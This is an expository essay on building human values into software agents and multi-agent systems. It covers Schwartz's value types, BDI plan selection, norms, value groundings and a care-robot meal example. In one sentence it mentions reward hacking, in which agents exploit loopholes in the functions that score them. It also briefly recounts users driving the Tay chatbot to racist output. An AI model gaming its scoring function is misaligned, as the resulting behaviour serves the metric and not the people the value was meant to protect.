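# Engineering Human Values into Software Agents and Multi-Agent Systems

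## Values, software agents and the two levels of design

Value engineering is the attempt to build human values such as health, equality or privacy into software agents, which are programs that take in information about their surroundings and choose their own actions in pursuit of goals. The work is mostly part of research on multi-agent systems, in which several agents share an environment, often with people. Researchers in that field expect very large populations of differently built agents to interact with each other and with human users. Montes (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, argues that designers have to put the relevant values into the system before they deploy it if those interactions are to respect what people hold dear. Designers can put the values in each agent or in the rules and institutions around it.

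### A robot, a meal and a kitchen

*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes a much simplified care robot that has to order and serve a meal for an elderly person. The person would most like pizza, but a frozen meal would be healthier. Toast would be cheap and easy on the environment but would provide poor nutrition. The robot has to weigh the person's wishes against diet, cost, speed of delivery and perhaps the carbon footprint.

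Their robot serves one person, but suppose it worked in a residential home, where robots from several makers share a kitchen and the residents and staff have agreed on house rules. A designer who wants meal choices to reflect health could give the robot some representation of health and have it rank possible meals by how healthy they are. Or the designer could leave the robots unchanged and change the kitchen's rules so that no robot can collect a meal that a resident's dietary prescription excludes.

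Each design covers cases that the other misses. Cranefield and colleagues point out that health bears on more than food. For example, someone who eats cake on a birthday while trying to lose weight does better to walk to the shop than to drive. A robot that reasons about health can apply the same standard to both decisions. The kitchen rule applies only in the kitchen, but it holds for every robot in the building, including those whose makers didn't consider health.

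### What a value is

Either design needs some account of what a value is, and many researchers on software agents take theirs from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, lists five features that all values share:

- Values are beliefs, but beliefs bound up with emotion. People who prize independence become agitated when something threatens it.
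- They refer to desirable goals.
- They reach beyond particular actions and situations. Honesty matters at work, in sport and among strangers. Norms and attitudes usually concern one kind of act, object or situation.
- They serve as standards by which people judge actions, policies, events and each other.
- They stand in an order of importance, and this order differs from person to person.

Other versions of the list, including the one in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), add a sixth feature. The trade-off among values guides behaviour, because almost any act bears on several values at once. Going to church may express tradition and security while working against pleasure and novelty. Schwartz (2022) adds that people rarely notice this, and become aware of their values mainly when an action would serve one and damage another.

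Schwartz's theory sorts values into ten broad types by the goal each expresses. He derives them from three requirements of human existence: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, because people cannot work together smoothly or keep a group going unless they hold back impulses that would hurt others.

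| Value type | Goal it expresses | Some specific values of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | freedom, creativity |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | a varied life, daring |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | ambition, capability |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth, authority |
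| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | social order, family security |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break expectations | politeness, obedience |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | devoutness, humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one deals with often | loyalty, helpfulness |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | equality, protecting the environment |

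The rows follow the circle in which Schwartz arranges the types, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, also borders self-direction at the top. Neighbouring types rest on similar motives, while types on opposite sides conflict. For example, a person who seeks personal success will often neglect others who need help, but seeking success is compatible with seeking status. On one axis of the circle, power and achievement (self-enhancement) oppose universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence). On the other, self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) oppose security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. People do pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times.

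Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) note in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that being healthy is a single item in Schwartz's survey, under the personal side of security. Health is therefore not one of the ten types. Wealth falls under power, and care for the environment falls under universalism, which is on the opposite side of the circle. The care robot faces this conflict if the cheapest pizza comes from the company with the worst environmental record.

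The evidence for the circle comes from surveys in which people rate how important various values are to them. Schwartz reports the same pattern of oppositions in samples from 67 nations, and *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) extends the evidence to 82 countries. The list of ten values is less certain than this pattern. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed and found no further basic value, though Schwartz accepts that nobody can prove the list complete. The borders between values are also partly a matter of choice, because the circle is a continuum. When Schwartz and colleagues divided it into 19 values, data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported that division too. Designers therefore have good reason to expect values to conflict in roughly these ways, but much less reason to hard-code the ten values as separate categories.

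Montes takes from Schwartz the claim that a value takes the form of a goal once a situation makes it relevant, but she does not rely on the ten types. This claim is the useful part for an engineer, because software agents already have goals. Someone must still choose the concrete goal or measure that stands for the value in a given context, a step called grounding.

### How a BDI agent chooses

The best-known design for agents with explicit goals is the belief-desire-intention architecture, or BDI. It grew out of work by the philosopher Michael Bratman on how people settle on plans and stick to them. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) used OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, to explain why an agent in a changing world needs all three components.

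Beliefs are the agent's current information. The agent needs to store them because it cannot sense everything at once. OASIS, for example, received wind readings from only some aircraft, at some times and places. Desires, which most programmers call goals, are the states of affairs the agent should bring about, and they may be incompatible with one another. Intentions are the goals and plans the agent has committed to. Without them, it would have to reconsider everything at each step, and the world might change while it was still calculating. But an agent that never reconsidered would carry on with plans that had stopped working. The part of OASIS that scheduled landings kept to its chosen order until all the aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer make its slot, so a change in the wind alone did not make it reconsider.

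A BDI agent usually chooses its plans from a library supplied by the programmer rather than inventing them. Each plan has three parts. The trigger names the goal or event that the plan responds to, the context condition states what the agent must believe for the plan to be suitable, and the body lists the steps. A plan for fetching pizza might have "get pizza" as its trigger, "the weather is good and the shop is nearby" as its context condition, and walking there, paying and walking back as its body.

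The agent then runs through a cycle, which de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey from 2020, describe in outline. For the care robot it goes like this:

1. The robot collects new events, such as a request for dinner or a subgoal left over from the previous round.
2. It updates its beliefs with whatever its sensors report.
3. It searches the library for plans whose trigger matches an event, and keeps those whose context condition holds. These are the applicable plans.
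4. It selects one of them. A plan for an outside event starts a new intention, while a plan for a subgoal joins the intention that produced the subgoal.
5. It carries out the next step of an intention, which may be an action or a further subgoal, and begins again.

If a plan fails, many BDI languages make the agent try another applicable plan for the same goal, and after that go back to the goal above it.

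Values could enter at the fourth step. Rain rules out the walk to the pizza shop because the context condition fails. But if the frozen meal and a delivered pizza are both applicable, the basic cycle offers no reason to prefer one. According to de Silva and colleagues, many languages choose arbitrarily or follow the order in which the plans appear in the program. Bratman's account of practical reasoning included what an agent "values and cares about", but the architecture has stores for beliefs, goals and intentions and none for values.

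Adding health to an agent's list of goals is not enough to represent it as a value, because an agent drops an ordinary goal once it has achieved it, and health is never finally achieved. BDI languages also offer maintenance goals, which last. For example, an agent can have the goal of keeping its battery charged, and act whenever the charge falls below 20 per cent. Maintenance goals are closer to values, but each still names one particular condition, while a value in Schwartz's sense has to rank options in different situations, such as meals and means of transport.

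### Many agents under shared rules

OASIS was also a multi-agent system, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes such systems as collections of agents that pursue their own goals while coordinating to achieve the system's goals. The field dates from the 1980s, and large language models have revived commercial interest in it. Technology companies now offer protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. Sifakis objects that these protocols supply only the channels and do not settle what agents should communicate or how to make their interactions reliable.

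One long-standing way to regulate those interactions is to give the system norms. Researchers have used the word in two senses, which Montes separates. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that spreads from agent to agent until most follow it. If the robots in the residential home all keep to the left of the corridor because each has copied the others, that convention exists only in each robot's internal data. Montes adopts the prescriptive sense, in which a norm is an explicit obligation, prohibition or permission. Such a norm usually comes from a central authority and exists outside the agents, which can consult it and reason about it. It typically states when it applies, whether it obliges, forbids or permits, and what act or state it concerns. For example, if a resident has a nut allergy, it is forbidden to serve that resident nuts.

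Designers can enforce a norm in two ways. Regimentation makes a violation impossible. For example, the kitchen hatch stays shut for any order that contains nuts. A sanction leaves the violation possible but penalises it, as when a robot that serves the nuts loses its place in the kitchen queue for a week. Regimentation removes some of the system's possible transitions between states, while a sanction changes the state a transition leads to. Sanctions also need someone to detect the violation and impose the penalty, which often means a further obligation for an enforcing agent. A system can use both, with a shut hatch for allergies and penalties for late deliveries.

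An institution combines norms with roles and enforcement procedures. In the home, for example, a meal service might have a dietitian who writes the prescriptions, a kitchen that checks orders against them and a committee that hears complaints. An organisation divides the work among agents. OASIS had one agent for each arriving aircraft, and separate agents to sequence the landings, model the wind, check trajectories and coordinate the other agents.

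### Where the line runs

The two places for building in a value correspond to a distinction Montes has drawn twice. *Engineering Pro-social Values in Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2022) distinguishes an individual approach, which works on the reasoning of single agents, from a collective approach, which works through norms for the whole system. Her thesis of the following year bases the distinction on what the designer works with, which is beliefs, goals and plans at the agent level, and organisations, institutions and "some interpretation of norms" at the system level. Montes calls the two kinds of approach "deeply intertwined" and says she separates them only loosely.

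Norms, enforcement and values all involve both levels. Conventions exist inside agents and prescriptions outside them, so the level at which a norm belongs depends on which kind the designer has in mind. A penalty deters the care robot only if the robot takes penalties into account when it selects a plan, so a sanction written into the system's rules depends on the agent's reasoning. Conversely, a regimented ban on pizza removes the option before the robot's ranking of meals can make any difference. Individuals hold values, but in Schwartz's theory they need them partly as a shared vocabulary for winning each other's cooperation, and Montes expects the values of a system's members to justify its norms.

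The line between the two levels is loose, but it still separates three positions. Some designers put values in the agent, so the robot compares meals by how healthy they are, and the result depends on how well it judges each case. Others put values in the rules, choosing norms for the kitchen that lead to healthy meals even when the robots have no notion of health. A third group does both, and gives agents an understanding of values that they can use to assess the norms that bind them. Montes belongs to this group. The goal of her thesis is an agent that can work out how well a set of norms serves a value, from its own point of view or another agent's.

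## How an abstract value becomes something a program can evaluate

Designers can build the value of health into the robot or into the kitchen's rules, but either way a program eventually has to rank one meal, or one set of rules, above another. It can't do this from the word "health" alone, so someone has to ground the value by supplying a condition the program can check or a quantity it can calculate. Much of the system's later behaviour depends on this choice.

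### Why a value has no slot of its own

Unlike the beliefs, goals and plans of a BDI agent, a value has no definite content until somebody places it in a situation. Montes gives the example of gender equality. At work it means equal recognition for equal work, in pay and promotion, while at home it means an even split of the chores. A program that stored only the rule about pay under the name "gender equality" could not determine whether a household was treating anyone unfairly, or derive the rule about chores from the rule about pay.

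People also interpret the same value differently in the same situation. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes the surrounding region. One person defends the factory because it brings the community jobs and prosperity, while another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both appeal to transcendence, which in Schwartz's scheme is concern for the welfare of others. They could agree on every fact about the factory, rank this value equally high, and still reach opposite verdicts. An agent that stored only the value and its importance therefore could not judge the factory. It would also need to know what counts as good for a community and how much jobs weigh against clean air.

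Values can conflict even when everyone agrees on what they mean. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives the example of a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with airbags and anti-lock brakes. The meanings of values also change over time. Engineers barely considered sustainability before the second half of the twentieth century, and safety requirements written for steel ships do not suit ships made of plastics and composites.

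Researchers often use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, which makes it harder to see how an abstract value becomes something a program can evaluate. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) found this in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, and suggest keeping the terms apart. In their account, values are the most general, goals are what people form from their values in a particular context, and preferences rank the options. They add that someone who inspects a system's goals will not necessarily be able to tell which values led to them. A good representation should therefore record how each goal was derived from values, as well as the goal itself.

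### Hierarchies and taxonomies

Van de Poel's values hierarchy translates abstract values into design requirements for engineering in general. It has values at the top, norms in the middle that define what respecting a value means in a given context, and design requirements at the bottom. These norms guide designers and need not bind the agents in a system. For the care robot, the value of health might lead to the norm that meals should fit the resident's prescription, and then to the requirement that the robot reject any dinner with more than two grams of salt. Engineers can also read the hierarchy upwards, asking what a requirement is for. If the dietitian later revises the advice on salt, the engineers will know which requirement to change and why it existed.

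Before anyone can work down the hierarchy, they have to choose a conception of the value, and this choice can matter more than the later steps. Van de Poel shows this with an e-health app that has to respect privacy:

- If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as it can, store the data anonymously where possible and delete them after a time.
- If privacy means control, the app needs an interface where users decide what to share with whom, and a database that keeps track of their decisions.
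- If privacy means that information flows only where it is appropriate, as when patients tell their doctor things they would not tell their employer, the designers have to establish the norms for sharing in advance and build them into the app.

An engineer told only that the app must respect privacy could build any of these three, and each would fall short by the standards of the other two.

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, turn the idea of a hierarchy into a data structure. Their example is uHelp, an app for finding help among acquaintances, such as someone to cover a shift or lend some chairs. The first community to use it was a group of single mothers, who understood fairness as balanced give and take and wanted to avoid members who kept asking for help but never offered any. A later community consisted of volunteers supporting older people,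 who were expected to ask for help without volunteering, so fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

A value taxonomy can represent both readings. It is a network of nodes in which arrows run from more general concepts to more specific ones and never loop back. Label nodes carry names, such as "fairness" or "balanced give and take". Property nodes, which may appear only at the bottom, carry conditions that a program can check, such as a limit on how unevenly tasks are divided among the volunteers. A concept can have more than one parent. "Equal treatment", for example, belongs under both equality and social justice.

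Each node can also have an importance, which in the uHelp example is a number from −1 (opposed) to 1. A parent's importance is the average of its children's, so it can never be higher than that of its most important child. Communities share one taxonomy and adapt it by changing the importances. For example, the volunteers who help older people set the properties about reciprocity to 0 and the even division of work to 0.9.

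To score a community, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the degree to which it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then average the results. Suppose balanced give and take has importance 1 and is satisfied to degree 0.5, and the even division of work has importance 0.5 and is satisfied to degree 0.9. The score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. Because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance, a community that satisfied both perfectly would score only 0.75. This makes it hard to compare scores from communities with different priorities.

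The example also shows how easily a formula can fail to match the value it stands for. Osman and d'Inverno imagine an early version of give and take that compares a member's requests with the number of times others chose that member to help. Someone who kept volunteering and was never picked would lose the right to ask, so they add a property that counts offers instead. But as printed, this property requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and the degree of satisfaction rises with the ratio. The best score would go to a member who constantly asks and rarely offers, which is the behaviour the single mothers wanted to avoid. The mistake is easy to correct and does not affect the framework, but the program would run without an error message, and only someone who compared the formula with the community's own words would notice it.

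### Thresholds and scores

An ordinary goal in a BDI agent is either achieved or not. Montes considers this too crude for values and proposes goals that an agent can satisfy to a degree, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Each goal also has a threshold, the degree of satisfaction the agent regards as enough, which is higher for more important values.

Economic equality, for example, can be measured by the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If the degree of satisfaction is 1 minus the index, and the index is currently 0.25, the goal is satisfied to degree 0.75. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 would try to reduce inequality, while an agent with a threshold of 0.6 would leave things as they are.

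In a weighted average, a very good result on one value can make up for a bad result on another. Thresholds prevent this by setting a minimum for each value. Van de Poel lists this approach, known as satisficing, among the standard ways of handling value conflicts in design. It suits values that people will not trade off, but it gives no guidance when no option meets every minimum.

*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) uses a more general representation. The meaning of a value v in a particular system is a function, f_v, which takes a state of the system and returns a number between −1 and 1. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, such as the wealth of every member of a society. A result near −1 means the state strongly opposes the value, 0 means it is neutral, and a result near 1 means it strongly promotes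 the value. Because the functions for all values have the same range, designers can compare how far a system promotes each value.

The function depends on the features that make up a state, so it generally cannot be reused in another system. For example, an f_v for equality in taxation cannot score the division of household chores. Montes and Sierra accept this limit and leave the choice of function to the designer, which gives the designer complete control over what the value means. Other researchers try to learn groundings from data.

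When several values matter, another function combines their scores. For equality and fairness, Montes and Sierra multiply the two scores, so the result is high only if both are high. They reverse the sign when both scores are negative, because the product would otherwise be positive and a society that was both unequal and unfair would count as a success.

### Equality in numbers

Montes and Sierra measure equality with the function 1 − 2 × Gini. If four people have wealth of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the absolute differences in wealth between each person and every other add up to 200, counting each pair in both directions. The Gini index is this sum divided by twice the square of the number of people times their average wealth, or 200 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.25. The equality score is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

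The same calculation gives these results for other groups of four:

| Wealth of the four people | Gini index | Score for equality |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 50, 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

Four people with 1 each get a perfect score, although all of them are poorer than the poorest person in the first row. This score is arguably correct, because the four are equal and prosperity is a separate value, but that resolves the problem only if the designer has included prosperity as well. A program that maximised this function alone would not favour helping the poor over destroying the wealth of the rich. It could make the first group perfectly equal by reducing everyone to 10.

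The fourth row is harder to defend. Two people own everything and two own nothing, yet the score is 0, which by definition means that the state is neutral towards equality. Few people who care about equality would agree. The zero comes from rescaling the Gini index to the range from −1 to 1, not from anyone's view of equality. The score also never falls below −0.5, even when one person has everything, because the index cannot exceed 0.75 with four people. If a designer combines this score with another that does reach −1, inequality will carry less weight than intended.

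The index also doesn't depend on who holds the wealth. If the people with 10 and 40 changed places, the score would stay the same, whether the new rich had worked for their money or stolen it. In Montes and Sierra's tax simulation, most of the tax evaders became the richest members of society under the taxes that scored best on equality.

Every measure leaves out part of the value it represents, and a designer can add other measures for prosperity or fairness. But omissions that are harmless when people use a measure to describe a society become more serious when a program uses it to choose actions. McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers often worry about reward hacking, in which agents learn to exploit loopholes in the function that scores them. Van de Poel describes an effect that doesn't depend on agents exploiting loopholes. An appliance designed for sustainability uses less energy,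 which makes it cheaper to run, so people may use it more and cancel the energy saving.

### From a value to running software

In a working system, a value's grounding has to fit with everything else the system must do. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do before anyone builds it, offers a method for this. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) treat values as goals, which they call normative goals, and model them alongside the system's ordinary goals and its goals for adapting to change.

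One example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. The record for one of its normative goals, Vital Signs Consent, lists the principle behind the goal (autonomy), the proxy for that principle (the patient's consent), the laws and medical ethics the goal comes from, and the condition the software must achieve. The engineers then break each goal down into tasks the system carries out while it runs, such as obtaining consent for full tracking. A tool translates the tasks into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that", with exceptions and time limits. The rules are close enough to ordinary language for doctors and lawyers to read, and precise enough for another tool to check for conflicts.

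In the example, the search found a conflict between consent and monitoring. A patient might switch from full to partial tracking while the system is following their vital signs outdoors. One rule requires outdoor tracking to stop once the new consent profile applies. Another requires that, once outdoor tracking has started, the system be carrying it out within 300 seconds. The controller cannot satisfy both rules, so it gets stuck.

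Silva Junior and colleagues brought together two experts in requirements engineering and the engineer of the sensor system to find a solution. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed that under partial tracking the system would anonymise the data and transmit them differently. They also removed the rule that had stopped outdoor tracking.

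The method worked as intended, since the conflict came to light before anyone deployed the rules, and the record shows which value was at stake. The solution is more doubtful. The goal was meant to protect autonomy, with consent as its proxy. Anonymising the data protects privacy, but tracking patients outdoors after they have refused it does not respect their decision. Van de Poel calls this kind of solution respecification, which means resolving a conflict by finding another adequate reading of a value. It is unclear whether the new reading is adequate, and no patient took part in the session to judge it. The study covered three participants and one system, so it shows that the method is feasible, but not how well it would work in a hospital.

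### Labels or outcomes

Programmers can also attach values directly to actions, plans or norms. They might mark the norm "ask before sharing medical data" as supporting privacy, and the program would then favour this norm whenever privacy matters. Montes objects that such values are only labels. The program can count them, but it has no representation of privacy and cannot check whether the norm protects it. In her view, a norm becomes moral only through its effects on the society that adopts it.

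*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) offers a much more careful version of labelling. It starts from the idea, common in ethics, that values are standards for judging actions. For each value, an action receives two numbers between −1 and 1. One measures how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the other how praiseworthy it is to skip it. The two can't both be positive or both be negative, since it makes no sense to praise someone for doing a thing and also for not doing it. The degree to which an obligation promotes a value is the number for performing the action minus the number for skipping it, divided by two. A prohibition of the same action gets the same degree with the opposite sign.

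In one example, agents walk from one place to another and may find rubbish in their way. For the value of civility, clearing up the rubbish scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0, because the rubbish is not the agent's own. An obligation to clear it therefore promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, clearing up scores −0.5 and leaving it scores 0.5, so the same obligation sets timeliness back by 0.5. Calculating these results doesn't require simulating the society, and anyone can trace them to the original judgements. The formula also guarantees some consistency. For instance, requiring an action and forbidding it can never both promote the same value.

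But the judgements themselves are inputs, so if people began to drop more litter because the next passer-by had to clear it up, the obligation would still score 0.4 for civility. An outcome-based measure such as f_v could detect the problem, provided that the state records how much litter there is. Montes and Sierra gain this advantage by insisting that designers test a norm's support for a value against its results. The test requires a model of how agents will respond to the norm, and if the model is wrong, the score will be too. McKinlay and colleagues list heavy computation and the difficulty of assigning a number to every outcome among the weaknesses of consequentialist designs in general. Rule-based designs are easier to build, but they are rigid and depend on the quality of their rules.

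Scoring outcomes can also miss wrongs that leave no trace in the state. Suppose the care robot reads a resident's diary and puts it back where it was. If the state describes only where things are and how healthy the resident is, f_v for privacy will be the same as before. A label on the action itself would catch the intrusion. Montes and Sierra normally score only the final state. They mention that one could score every state along the way, but that would help only if some state recorded that the robot had read the diary.

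Once states record what agents have done, the two approaches become more similar. A function can give a low score to any state whose history contains a lie, which amounts to labelling lying as wrong. Osman and d'Inverno allow for this in their taxonomies, where a property may concern an action itself, such as the rule that lying is never acceptable. Both approaches also depend on human judgement, either in scoring actions or in choosing f_v. But after the designer has supplied those judgements, evidence about consequences can change how a norm is evaluated only if the designer uses f_v. This favours evaluating outcomes for values that concern the state of a whole society, such as equality of wealth, where good intentions often fail to produce the intended result. Labels on actions are often the better choice for values that concern how one person may treat another, such as honesty and privacy.

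### Can a value be "in" a program at all?

Some critics reject the idea of building values into software, however the values are represented. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, argue that "embedding" treats values as fixed things that engineers can insert into a machine, when in fact values are social and people keep reinterpreting them. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when it came to require doctors to obtain patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. Code, they argue, is a different kind of thing from values, and it has effects only in combination with the people who write, use and respond to it.

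Lambrecht and Tucker followed a job advertisement in science and engineering through a social network. The advertisement was meant to be neutral between men and women, but fewer women saw it. The network auctioned each advertising space, and young women were expensive to reach because many other advertisers wanted their attention. The gender bias resulted from the whole arrangement, and no line of code contained it. Johnson and Verdicchio make a similar point about Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. If its designers had embedded the value of defending Israeli lives, and Hamas then found a tactic that got missiles through, the code would be unchanged, so it is unclear what would have happened to the embedded value.

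Johnson and Verdicchio's alternative is co-production, the view from science and technology studies that technology and society continually shape each other. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, began publishing racist messages within a day because some users had set out to make it do so. Society's racism shaped Tay, and they argue that Tay in turn gave people a new example of what racism can be. If a technology can change what a value means, the meaning its designers fixed beforehand may no longer apply once people use the system.

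Engineers have a good reply to part of this. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that a team may agree to treat a line of code as an instance of a value if this helps the team work, though they think it misleads the public. A grounding is an agreement of this kind. Montes and Sierra use a number to stand for equality in one system, and they expect it to be useless elsewhere. Van de Poel, whose earlier work Johnson and Verdicchio criticise, does hold the view they reject, that designers can embed values in a technology. But he claims only that embedding a value makes people more likely to realise it when they use the technology. He also asks designers to keep monitoring their products and redesign them when values change.

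The advertising case even supports measuring outcomes. An engineer would find no bias in the code but would discover the problem by defining fairness in terms of who sees the advertisement, because that depends on the advertisers and the auction as well as the program. The objection applies more strongly to labels, since they settle how an action is judged before anyone knows how people will respond to it.

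The reply is weaker when the meaning of the value itself changes. Van de Poel gives the example of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, which people felt invaded their privacy even when it was not recording. A measure of privacy based on the data collected would have detected no problem, because the device had made another kind of privacy important, that of the space around a person. Someone has to notice such a change and revise the grounding, because a score built on the old meaning will not reveal it. McKinlay and colleagues also warn that autonomous agents may alter the values people hold. If so, even a survey that found users content with a grounding would be weak evidence that it was good, because the system might have shaped how they understood the value.

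## Values inside the agent: choosing plans

A designer who has grounded the value of health still has to make it affect what the robot does. In a BDI agent, the natural place to do this is the choice among applicable plans. Cranefield and colleagues accept that a fixed order of plans, or a fixed criterion such as speed, works when all of an agent's goals concern one kind of situation. But a companion robot that serves dinner, books transport and reminds people to take their medicine would need a separate ordering for each task, with nothing to keep the orderings consistent.

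Values can supply that consistency, since the same standard of health applies to meals and journeys. They can also fit the robot to the person it serves. People rank the same basic values differently, so a maker could sell one robot with one library of plans and let each resident's priorities determine how it chooses. Those priorities are fairly stable over a lifetime, which makes them a steadier guide than a person's current taste in food. They also make the robot easier to predict, because someone who knows that it puts health before cost can guess what it will do in a new situation. A rulebook covering every situation would be too long to remember.

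A robot that weighs values at the moment of choice can also take account of details that a kitchen rule written in advance cannot, such as the rain outside or the lunch that a resident skipped. Cranefield and colleagues do not claim that every decision comes directly from values. Many follow norms or long-term goals, though people often choose those norms and goals because of their values.

### Plans with numbers attached

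Their method starts from a goal-plan tree, a diagram of the ways an agent could achieve a goal. Each goal branches into alternative plans, any one of which would achieve it, and each plan branches into subgoals, all of which the agent must achieve. In the meal example, the goal of feeding the user has a single plan with three subgoals: choose a meal, prepare it and have the user eat it. The meal can be toast, a frozen dinner or pizza, and the pizza can come from a local company within walking distance or from a multinational that is cheaper but less sustainable.

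The programmer then annotates plans with their effects on four values: desire (giving users what they want), health, wealth and sustainability. Visser, Dignum and colleagues (2016) had already attached preferences to the plans of BDI agents in a similar way. Cranefield and colleagues use values instead so that one standard can apply to quite different actions. Eating pizza, for example, lowers health by 5, and walking to fetch it raises health by 4. The robot can walk only in good weather, which has a probability of one half, so the expected change in health from local pizza is −5 + 2 = −3. The same addition for every meal and value gives these totals:

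| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

How much each change matters depends on the user's situation. Every value v has a target, T(v), and a current state, S(v), which measures how far the user's life satisfies the value at the moment. The state decays over time if nothing promotes the value. Someone who has gone a long while without coffee, for instance, has a low state for pleasure and a more urgent need for it. Each value also has a salience, sal(v, g), which is its relevance to the goal g and which the designer supplies. The current importance of a value is

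sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v)), where f(x) = max(x, 0)².

The agent chooses the course of action that minimizes the sum of these importances, calculated after the action. Because of the maximum, a value that has reached its target adds nothing to the sum, and raising it further makes no difference. Because of the square, large shortfalls count for much more than small ones. With a target of 100, raising a value from 50 to 60 reduces its contribution by 900, from 2,500 to 1,600, while raising it from 90 to 100 reduces it by only 100.

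This lets the robot allow a birthday cake without giving up on health. The cake lowers the state of health a little, so health counts for more at the next meal, and the programmer needs no special rule about birthdays. The states carry the effects of one decision over to the next, even when the decisions concern different tasks.

Cranefield and colleagues add a design constraint from Schwartz that opposing values cannot both be important at the same time. Their own example does not fit this constraint well, because wealth and sustainability lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle but are both below target and equally salient. A programmer can ignore the constraint because the formula runs without it.

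### From the tree to a solver

The robot cannot simply take the best branch at each goal, because the choices depend on one another. If it picks the local company when choosing the meal, it has to fetch the pizza from that company later, and only then is walking an option. Cranefield and colleagues therefore translate the whole tree into a set of constraints:

- Each goal and plan gets a variable that holds its effects on the four values.
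- The effects of a plan are the sum of the effects of its subgoals.
- For each goal, the agent chooses exactly one plan. The goal takes on that plan's effects, and the plan's context condition must hold.
- Where the outcome depends on something the agent does not yet know, such as the weather, the effects are an average weighted by probability.

A standard optimisation program then searches for the combination with the smallest sum. After the robot has looked outside to check the weather, it optimises the remaining steps again. The programmer marks the goals for which the agent should consult values, and the agent handles the rest as usual. The method works with Jason, an existing BDI language, without changes to the language.

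If the chosen plan fails, perhaps because the pizza shop is closed, the agent must be free to try something else, so its recovery plan pursues the goal without the solver's instructions. The agent then stops taking values into account unless the programmer calls the solver again at that point.

### The meal example, recalculated

Suppose that all four targets are 100, all saliences are equal, and the current states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose local pizza. But their printed formula favours the frozen meal. Local pizza would bring health down to 47, which is 53 short of the target and contributes 53² = 2,809. The other contributions follow in the same way:

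| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 0 | 1,600 | 729 | 4,225 | 6,554 |
| Toast | 0 | 3,600 | 441 | 3,600 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | 0 | 2,809 | 1,600 | 5,112 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | 0 | 3,025 | 900 | 7,225 | 11,150 |

The total before dinner is 9,300, so by this measure local pizza is worse than no meal at all.

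Changing the saliences would not make local pizza win. Desire is already above its target, so pizza gets no credit for being what the user wants, and the frozen meal does better than local pizza on each of the other three values. With any non-negative weights, local pizza can at best tie. The frozen meal also has the lower, better score if the shortfalls are not squared, at 132 against 164.5 for local pizza. Even if the state of desire were 0 rather than 110, the frozen meal would still win with squared shortfalls, by 14,654 to 15,921.

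Local pizza can win under a different formula. Elsewhere, Cranefield and colleagues describe their method as a weighted sum. One could drop the targets, multiply each change in the first table by a weight, and add the results. Local pizza scores 10 points higher than the frozen meal on desire but 32.5 points lower on the other three values combined, so it comes out best once desire weighs more than 3.25 times as much as each of the others. With equal weights, the frozen meal wins by 28 to 5.5.

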